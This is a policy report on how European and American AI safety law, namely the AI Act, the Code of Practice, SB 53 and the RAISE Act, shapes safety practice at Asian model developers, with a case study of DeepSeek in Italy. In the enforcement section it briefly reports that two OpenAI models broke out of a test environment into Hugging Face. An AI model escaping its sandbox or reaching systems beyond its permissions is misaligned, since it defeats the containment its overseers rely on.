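# How European and American Rules Affect Safety Practice at Japanese, Korean and Chinese AI Developers

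## The foreign rules, the developers and how change can be measured

A company in Seoul, Tokyo or Hangzhou that builds an AI model and offers it abroad comes under safety rules written by foreign legislatures. The most demanding is the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the bloc. California and New York have narrower statutes. In response, the company might test its models more rigorously, retrain one or withhold another. It might also hire a law firm, publish a document and change nothing else. These responses look alike from outside for a good while, because both start with a document and companies rarely disclose what they spend on model safety. To tell them apart, observers need to know what the rules require, which for many developers is less than the Act's reputation suggests, and agree beforehand on what would count as a real change.

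### What the AI Act requires of model makers

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, sorts them first by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. This threshold is low enough that even a small model can come close to it. By a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of one), so a model with a billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10^22 operations.

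Headquarters make no difference. A company becomes a "provider" when it puts a model on the EU market under its own name, and the Commission counts access through an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), a cloud service, an app with the model inside, or a download. On that reading a laboratory in Hangzhou that posts an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can be supplying the European market without a single paying customer there. Companies that adapt somebody else's model get much gentler treatment. They become providers only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they document just their own changes. Some Japanese and Korean products rest on American or Chinese open-weight models, so this carve-out probably keeps a fair number of them outside the model rules. (All this is the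 Commission's interpretation. The EU's Court of Justice has the last word.)

Article 53 requires four things of every provider, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing process and its evaluation results, ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. It must give downstream firms, which build the model into their own products, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it trained on. The article is weak as safety law because it requires providers to record their evaluation results but attaches no consequence to bad ones.

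A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before the model reaches the market. Article 54 gives the representative real work, though the role may often be a formality in practice. According to the copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the representative must check that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties, keep the file for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

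The Act's safety duties proper are in Article 55, which applies only to systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Many recent Chinese models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in this estimate, so even an enormous model can be near the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model should not be classified as systemic-risk.

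The duties that follow, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, differ in kind from Article 53's. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

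Open-weight developers have fewer of these obligations if they qualify for the open-source exemption, which does not cover systemic-risk models. Exempt developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities, provide information to downstream firms or appoint an EU representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission adds that the developer must not monetise the model. A licence that forbids commercial use, such as those the Korean laboratory LG AI Research has attached to several of its models, would probably not qualify.

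If a Chinese laboratory trains a model with less than 10^25 floating-point operations and releases it under a properly open licence, European rules require only two documents from it. Both concern copyright and training data, and neither addresses whether the model will help someone write malware. Above that threshold, all the European obligations apply.

### The Code of Practice and its two documents

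Article 55 is short, and "state of the art" can be read broadly or narrowly. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. A model maker can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the code. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for the Article 53 documentation, the copyright chapter offers ways to comply with EU copyright law, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

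None of the developers introduced below appears on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code, but the Code still serves as a benchmark for companies that have not signed it. The Commission expects a non-signatory to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

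Its safety chapter centres on two documents. One is a safety framework, which sets out the company's general approach to severe risks: which risks it tests for, what results would be unacceptable and what it would then do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a framework has to name the points during development at which the company will run lighter tests, define tiers of risk and justify which are acceptable, list the safeguards each tier would require, estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier, and say who inside the company is responsible. The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code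 of Practice* (2025), and must reassess the framework at least once a year.

The other document is a report on each model, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens to the model cards that developers already publish alongside releases. The company sends it to the AI Office before release, and it records how the company applied its framework to that model. To apply the framework, the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The public may see little of this, since under the Code companies need only publish summaries, and only where publication would help to reduce risk.

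In an attached statement, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had written it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it or add tests based on capability. The chapter was therefore not designed for an Asian developer whose model is just over the threshold and well behind the frontier. Such a developer can make that argument to the Commission, but if the Commission is not persuaded, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold.

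### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for model makers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the business reporter Gao (2026) told Chinese readers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Gao also reports that the EU's "omnibus" amendments delayed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules concern uses of AI, and headlines about Brussels delaying the AI Act usually refer to them.

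A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, under the clause reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. Any before-and-after comparison needs to account for this later deadline. DeepSeek, for example, does not yet have to bring R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, into compliance, so missing paperwork for R1 is not evidence that the company is defying the rules.

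The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Samsung the percentage would come to billions of euros. For a start-up it is the €15 million that hurts. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists what can trigger a fine: a deliberate or negligent breach, a refused or misleading answer to an information request, a failure to carry out measures the Commission has asked for, or a refusal to let it evaluate the model. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which for a company selling into Europe may be the greater threat. (Nobody can recall weights that a hundred thousand people have already downloaded.)

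It is unclear how strictly the AI Office will enforce the rules. The European Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. It has opened complaint channels for the public, downstream firms and whistleblowers, so a German software company that gets poor documentation from its Korean supplier can now report it. But the Office still depends heavily on what providers tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI, which has signed the Code, confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Gao. The Office is unlikely to find it easier to monitor a developer in Beijing that has not signed the Code.

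### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. This figure includes the revenue of affiliates, which the statute defines by common control (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), so a laboratory inside a conglomerate cannot avoid these duties just because its own revenue is small. For most Asian developers, the compute threshold matters more than the revenue threshold.

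A large developer must write, follow and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a reason, within 30 days. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists the other duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. A large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and must regularly report to the state's emergency office on risks from models it uses internally. Serious incidents must be reported to the same office. Penalties reach $1 million, as BillTrack50 notes, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

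An obvious criticism of SB 53 is that it makes a company publish what it does without requiring it to do much. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could lawfully declare that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. That seems right about the text, though a company that made such a declaration would invite criticism, and a false statement is riskier than silence. The group advocates a stronger federal law and preferred New York's bill as a model because it required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risk.

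New York then moved closer to California's rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records that a follow-up bill in January 2026 largely copied California's approach. The amendment became law in March, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and removed most of the contrast with California that the advocates had relied on. The amended law applies to large developers of the most capable models. It requires published frameworks and incident reports, and sets up a new state office to receive them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

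As of December 2026, SB 53 is in force. The RAISE Act has been enacted and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which adds that the two states' laws are similar enough to spare developers much of the extra compliance burden that critics of state laws had predicted. Federal officials and lawmakers have tried several times to override such laws. On 11 December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI regulation (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*), but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models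 (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft has become law. After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state rules to survive for now, with a federal standard possible later.

California, at least, is willing to sue. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a suit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

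### The developers

The comparison covers nineteen companies, six of them Korean. Naver runs Korea's main search engine and makes the HyperCLOVA X models. LG AI Research releases the EXAONE family, mostly with open weights. Samsung has built its Gauss models largely for its own devices and staff. Kakao, which operates the messaging app that nearly every Korean uses, makes the Kanana models. SK Telecom, the largest mobile carrier, makes A.X. Upstage, the only start-up of the six, sells its Solar models to businesses.

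Most of the Japanese developers are telecoms and electronics companies with customers in Japan. NTT, the former telephone monopoly, designed tsuzumi to be small enough to run on a client's own machines. NEC makes the cotomi models. Fujitsu developed Takane with the Canadian company Cohere. SoftBank, better known abroad as an investor, trains the Sarashina models through a subsidiary. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo machine-learning company, makes PLaMo. Sakana AI, whose founders include former Google researchers, is known more for combining existing models than for training very large ones.

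The Chinese developers have far more users abroad, partly because many of them give away their models' weights. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, publishes Qwen, which developers around the world build on. Z.ai, until recently called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot makes Kimi. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models and a companion app. Tencent, which owns WeChat, makes Hunyuan, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seed models behind it.

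Foreign rules start to affect these companies at different times, and may never affect some of them. Exposure is the point at which a foreign rule starts to apply to a developer, or at which the developer gains a commercial reason to act as if it did. A Chinese laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and offers it in Europe reaches that point because the law applies to it. A Japanese company that sells to ministries in Tokyo may reach it only when a European client's purchasing department sends a questionnaire.

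### Five signs of a real change

This report measures change by alignment investment, meaning the staff, computing power and time used to make a model behave as intended and to test whether it does. It discounts compliance artefacts, which are documents, notices or contract terms that satisfy a rule but leave the model and the decisions about it unchanged.

A published safety framework may reflect a change in practice or only a change in paperwork. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, has written a sample framework for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on sources that include SB 53. An earlier METR version is in the public domain and available in simplified Chinese. These templates help companies that want to start safety work, but a company with no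 such intention could put its own name on one and quickly have a presentable document. Five kinds of evidence are harder to produce from a template.

The most telling sign of a change in safety practice is a release decision that changed because of a test result. The company delays a model, limits who can use it, or keeps the weights private, and can identify the result that led it to do so. The Code requires signatories to go ahead only when they have judged the risks acceptable, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) uses that requirement as a go/no-go rule for comparing companies. Some changes in release decisions look similar but aren't evidence of safer practice. A developer might skip Europe to avoid the rule, or stop publishing weights because it wants to sell access.

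Changes to the model itself also matter a lot, provided they reach every market. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, and outside testers can check for the difference by running the old and new versions side by side. A filter on the European website leaves the model unchanged. If the weights are open, even a good filter protects only people who use the company's own service, because anyone who downloads the model gets it without the filter. The Code requires safeguards throughout a model's life, one of the measures compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). This requirement is therefore hardest to meet for open-weight releases, which Chinese developers favour.

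Repeated testing is another sign that a company has built the capacity to test, since plenty of companies have run one impressive safety test for one launch. A company with that capacity will run comparable dangerous-capability evaluations on each new model and publish the bad results along with the good. These evaluations test whether a model can help with serious harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The same goes for tests relevant to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. All of these tests need specialist staff and a fair amount of computing power every time, so a steady series is about the closest an outsider can get to seeing what a company spends on them. The Code, however, does not require signatories to redo the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

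Named people with the authority to stop a release are weaker evidence, because an organisation chart is easy to draw up. A committee that has publicly named members, reports to the board and has blocked a release is stronger evidence than a "responsible AI office" of unknown size. The Code requires signatories to define who owns, supports, monitors and checks the handling of systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison listed a published framework for each of five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so for those three there was no document to check for people with this authority.

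Finally, outsiders must be able to check developers' safety claims. Under the Code, a signatory gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of its model, including ones with few safety restrictions, and promises not to retaliate against good-faith testing. Open-weight developers provide much of this as a side effect of their release method, since anyone can download and test their models. This probably shouldn't count as safety spending, but it makes their claims easier to verify than those of a Korean or Japanese company whose model is available only under a corporate contract.

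All five signs depend on public information, so they can miss real changes. Articles 53 and 55 both place what a provider gives the authorities under confidentiality rules, so a developer could be sending Brussels serious test results that nobody else will see. A lack of visible change is therefore weak evidence of no change, especially for a company that publishes little. When a change is visible, its cause can be hard to identify. A Korean company that began testing in 2026 may have been responding to the AI Act, a new law at home or a large customer, and the date alone is not enough to tell which. Better evidence would be a change that matches details specific to the foreign rule, such as a test that appears only once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or a report that uses the Code's risk categories where the home government uses others.

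## The case that foreign rules raise safety practice everywhere

A Chinese or Korean developer that wants European customers has to meet European rules. If that means changing the model, and a second model for other markets would cost too much, the developer will offer the safer one everywhere, including in countries that have no such law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this mechanism in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argued that EU standards spread beyond the EU without treaties or other countries' cooperation, because companies have commercial reasons to adopt them.

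### Companies and copied laws

In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her work, Bradford (2021) describes two ways EU rules can spread. In the de facto effect, companies apply an EU rule worldwide although no other government requires it. In the de jure effect, other governments pass similar laws. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because exporters that have already paid to comply often lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic rivals.

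EU rules can affect a company through its European sales or through domestic laws that borrow from them, and the evidence makes the two easy to confuse. If a Korean company runs a new test because of a Korean statute that borrows from EU law, the EU has had some influence, but not through the company's European sales, because a competitor with no European customers would have to run the same test.

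Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* and tentatively expected both effects for parts of the law. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy it, because Chinese legislators had already modelled laws on EU rules for data protection, chemicals and hazardous substances. They were less sure that lobbying by exporters would help spread the law. Researchers had demonstrated this for only one EU regulation, an environmental audit scheme.

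Other jurisdictions have so far copied few of the AI Act's binding requirements. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Sixteen of them address at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample other than the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. If European testing requirements are changing practice in Asia, they are probably doing so mainly through companies rather than through other countries' laws.

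### Bradford's conditions applied to a language model

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets five conditions for the company route. The first is that the market must be too valuable for a company to give up, which depends on its sales there relative to its sales elsewhere. In her example, Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, adapted to an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals, while the directive made almost no difference to American carmakers, which sold virtually none there. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and some of the estimates they collected exceeded 20%.

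The regulator also needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The EU has formally had this power over model providers since August 2026. It is less certain that the AI Office has enough specialists to judge a biological-weapons evaluation from a developer in Hangzhou.

The EU's rules must also be stricter than the alternatives to raise safety practice elsewhere. For systemic-risk models they are, at least on testing, because California largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. But the Act requires no safety testing for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so this condition mostly fails for them. NTT's small tsuzumi model is almost certainly below that threshold. If NTT applied the Act's rules for such models in every country it sold to, its customers would not get safer models.

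The fourth condition is that whatever the EU regulates cannot easily move away. European consumers stay in Europe, whereas capital can leave, and a developer cannot avoid the Act by moving its laboratory because the Act applies to any model that reaches the EU market. The condition holds less clearly for open-weight models. If a developer stopped offering one in Europe, people there could often still get a copy from someone else, so the developer might lose few users by leaving.

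These conditions only get a company to comply inside Europe. Whether compliance spreads depends on the fifth condition, that following different standards in different markets is impractical or too expensive. Bradford says this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory", and it is also the hardest to apply to AI.

### What a developer can vary by market

Sometimes the law makes separate standards impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval no longer mattered, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In other cases the obstacle is cost, as when Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with EU chemical rules, including what it sold elsewhere. Film distributors, by contrast, could sell different versions of DVDs cheaply by using region codes.

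Siegmann and Anderljung treat the decision as a comparison of profits outside the EU. In simplified notation, a company offers its EU-compliant version everywhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is what the compliant version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant there, such as staff to monitor more users. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate version made for other markets. F is the fixed cost of making that version comply with those markets' own rules, and D is the cost of developing and maintaining two versions. Neither side includes the initial cost of meeting EU rules, because the company must pay it in either case to sell in Europe.

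For a language model, the argument is mostly about D, which depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. They can diverge as early as the training data. A developer that removed dangerous biology material only for Europe would have to train the model twice. At the scale of a systemic-risk model, hardly any developer would do that, so filtering of training data should spread.

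Alignment tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, comes after the expensive part of training. Developers normally do it once per model, which helps safety practices required in one market spread to others, but they could tune a second version for a different market. Siegmann and Anderljung themselves list fine-tuning among the changes that a company might make cheaply for one market. However, a second version needs its own tests and updates. Later training has also become a bigger part of the work. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and parameter count as GLM-5.2, and that more of this training raised its completion rate on coding tasks by over 50%, as 李 (2026) reports in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. Separating safety tuning by market would be expensive if it is mixed in with the rest of this later training,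 but not if it is a short final step.

A developer needs to run dangerous-capability evaluations only once per model, and a finding that the model can help design a pathogen is relevant in every market. But it protects people outside Europe only if the developer responds with a change that applies everywhere, such as retraining the model or delaying its release. The developer could instead add a filter only to its European service.

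Filters, user notices and contract terms can differ by country at almost no cost. A company can check customers' locations and show a disclaimer only to those in Europe. Monitoring how people use the model is also easy to confine to Europe, because much of its cost grows with the number of users. The theory gives little reason to expect these measures to spread, unless customers elsewhere start to see them as a sign of quality.

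The argument is considerably stronger for open-weight models, because the developer usually publishes the same weights worldwide. Any change it makes to them for Europe therefore reaches everyone. Users can remove some of the safety tuning, but most probably won't.

Specialists still disagree about how much of the EU's regime applies to the model itself. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Christoph (2026) argues that developers can sell the same model everywhere with fuller documents for Europeans, although the most advanced models may eventually be an exception. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model throughout, which makes the Code a global baseline for companies that sign it. Iradukunda seems right about the Code's text, but none of the nineteen developers is a listed signatory, so for them the argument for a global baseline depends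 on Article 55, which is vaguer.

### How much foreign revenue is at stake

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that foreign rules would spread to China through companies. They wrote that the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and that those that did, such as ByteDance with TikTok, tended to have separate products for foreign markets already. The first reason is now out of date. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives impressions from an AI conference in Shanghai that July. In it, Graylin writes that foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories and supplies a rising share of their revenue, while text and assistant services earn little at home. Companies planning to expand abroad often resist state investment because state ownership can hurt them there, which suggests that foreign customers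 already influence decisions made in China.

Z.ai's accounts for 2025 give the theory much less support. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports a presence in 218 countries and regions. But the notes to the accounts state that revenue came "substantially" from customers in China, and so give no geographical breakdown. Of the year's 724 million yuan, 73.7% came from installing models on clients' own systems. Losing Europe in 2025 would probably have cost Z.ai very little. The announcement's summary of risks includes increasingly strict AI regulation in China but mentions no European or American AI law, though the summary is not exhaustive and refers readers to the prospectus for more.

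Z.ai's API and platform sales then rose from 15.2% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86.5%, or 825 million yuan, in the first half of 2026, according to 李. Total revenue for the half-year was 954 million yuan, or $142 million by the conversion in The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. By August, annual recurring revenue had reached $1.6 billion, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That is more than five times the annualized revenue of the first half. An API is far easier to sell abroad than an installation in a client's server room, so Z.ai's foreign share of revenue has probably grown, although none of these reports gives that figure.

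The size of that share matters a lot. Suppose a fifth of Z.ai's sales were European, in line with estimates of Europe's share of world AI spending. At the August rate, that would be $320 million a year, and few companies would give that up to avoid a testing programme. If the share were 2%, it would be $32 million, and leaving Europe might look reasonable.

MiniMax's companion app and video tools need no local sales office, so the company probably had more to lose abroad in 2025 than Z.ai did. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Graylin, so the threat of lost sales gives European regulators little influence over it. The market-size condition fails for Japanese companies whose customers are nearly all in Japan, so the other conditions do not matter for them.

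### Objections and replies

Free downloads earn their developers little in Europe, and a company with no European revenue has none to lose by ignoring European law. Defenders of the theory can reply that many of these developers also sell API access to the same model, and that free downloads help advertise it. Reputation could matter too. Bradford notes that some companies keep one high standard because they cannot risk suggesting that other customers matter less than Europeans. These replies are fairly persuasive for Z.ai, which now has a large paid service, but not very persuasive for a laboratory that gives its models away and has other sources of money.

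Enforcement is another weak point. Schwab and colleagues report Anton Leicht's argument that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. Siegmann and Anderljung agree that without enforcement, companies could break the rules even inside Europe, leaving nothing to spread. The usual reply is that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, changed how American companies operate. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, attribute that change to fear. Meta earned roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and regulators had fined it more than €2.5 billion. By December 2026 the AI Office had held its powers for only four months, too short to build a similar record. Even the GDPR spread only partially. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the right both to delete their data and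 to take it elsewhere.

Mei and Broyde raise this history mainly to criticise Bradford, who in their view mistakes fear of exclusion for agreement with European values. Their criticism doesn't refute the mechanism, since Bradford wrote in 2014 that companies would often prefer a different rule and adjust reluctantly. But motive does affect the resulting safety work, because a company acting out of fear will concentrate on what a regulator can check. Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. This is compatible with the theory, because such laboratories should do more when the rules demand more, but it also suggests that they will do only the minimum required.

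The EU's delays do less damage than critics suggest, because they don't change the duties of model makers. But they do weaken indirect pressure from customers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected developers to build EU requirements into their models by default, so that customers could make compliant products from them. Until the postponed high-risk rules apply, a European company that uses a Korean model to screen job applicants has less reason to press its supplier to meet those requirements.

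### What should be visible if the theory is right

If access to the European market drives safety improvements, developers with substantial revenue in Europe should improve their safety work earlier and more than otherwise similar companies without it, whatever country they come from. If a Japanese developer with only domestic clients improves just as much as Z.ai, European market access is probably not the cause.

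If the AI Act is changing practice, companies should also run dangerous-capability evaluations on models trained with more than 10^25 operations that they do not run on their smaller models. This difference should appear in releases after August 2025 and become more consistent once fines became possible a year later. If a company tests all its models equally, the AI Act would not explain its testing, even if that testing is excellent.

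Most importantly, safety improvements should appear in the model that everyone gets. A Chinese model that refuses to help with malware through its European API should also refuse through its domestic API, and in the downloadable version before anyone modifies it. Differences in notices and contracts between countries would not count against the theory, but a European version with safety tuning that the company leaves out elsewhere would be strong evidence against it.

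## The case that foreign rules produce separate paperwork for export markets

A developer can comply with a European rule without changing what its other customers use. The most sceptical view of foreign regulation is that most Asian developers will write the documents Brussels asks for, show them to Europeans, and build and release models as before. This doesn't require dishonesty, because a small laboratory that gets a letter from a foreign regulator will look for the easiest lawful response, which is usually to write a document.

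### Why organisations keep rules and work apart

Sociologists call this behaviour decoupling, meaning a gap between what an organisation displays and what it does. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations have many offices, policies and job titles that do little for their work because governments, funders and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. These structures often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them separate from it and discourage close inspection.

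Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how American employers responded to civil-rights laws that forbade discrimination but gave little detail on how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define compliance. The same could happen under the AI Act, because its "state of the art" standard is also loose. If the AI Office receives dozens of tidy safety frameworks and has few specialists to question them, producing such a document could become the legal standard for compliance.

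In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished between companies that ignore the policies they adopt and companies that follow policies that do not serve their goals. They argued that the second problem is becoming more common because audits and reporting duties have made policies harder to ignore.

In AI safety, an ignored policy is fairly easy to expose, because a regulator can ask for the results of a promised test and find that there are none. A policy that the company follows to no purpose is much harder to catch. Suppose a developer devotes staff and computing to checking that each new model refuses to help design a pathogen, records a pass and publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away, so the test is weak evidence of how the model will behave for someone who wants to misuse it. To notice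 this, an inspector must judge whether the test measures the danger, and specialists often disagree about that. Experience will not settle the question soon, because catastrophes are rare and a useless test can have the same clean record as a good one for years. A steady series of evaluations is therefore better evidence that a developer is spending money on testing than that its models are safe.

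### Ways to comply in one market only

If this view is right, developers will choose the measures that are cheapest to confine to one market, such as notices, filters on the hosted service and contract terms. A warning can depend on the language a user types in, and a privacy policy can have an extra clause for residents of named countries. A contract can make the customer responsible for complying with European law. A company can also leave a market by pulling its app from local stores or refusing to license its model there. In each case, people elsewhere get the same model as before.

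### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

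DeepSeek then began to write documents for Europe. On 14 February it published a privacy policy with a clause for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which gave the legal grounds for each use of their data and listed their rights (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). On 28 May, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to appoint an EU representative, it appointed an outside firm in Vienna. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in February 2026, still contains the clause and still states that the company stores personal data in China. DeepSeek improved its disclosure of this practice, which the Garante had objected to, but did not stop it. The Italian ban was still in force in January 2026.

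A second Italian regulator got further with DeepSeek. The competition authority, AGCM (2025), which also enforces consumer law, opened a case in April 2025, arguing that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models produce. When DeepSeek did not respond to the first notice, AGCM published it in its bulletin in June. By September DeepSeek had lawyers in Milan and had proposed commitments, which AGCM accepted on 16 December.

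DeepSeek's existing warning told users, in English, that answers were "for reference only". The company promised a permanent Italian warning under the chat box, telling users always to check answers because they may be inaccurate. The same warning would appear on the sign-up page, and answers on medical, legal or financial questions would end with another. DeepSeek would also translate its terms of use into Italian, which AGCM remarked would be the first time it had adapted its site to any one country. The chat warnings would appear when a user typed in Italian, and the translated terms when the user's internet address was Italian, so nothing would change for a Spaniard writing in Spanish.

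DeepSeek also made one promise about the model itself, undertaking to reduce hallucinations by filtering poor-quality training data, tuning the model on specially written questions and answers, penalising invented statements during reinforcement learning, and favouring authoritative sources in live search. Most of that would benefit users everywhere, which makes it the best evidence against the sceptical view in the Italian case, but the evidence is thin. In the commitments it filed, DeepSeek (2025) described much of the work as already done, including the questions and answers, the penalties and the live search. Every developer also has commercial reasons to want fewer hallucinations. AGCM considered the notices sufficient by themselves and treated the technical work as a welcome extra. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) points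 out that DeepSeek has to report that it carried out the measures but does not have to show that its error rate fell.

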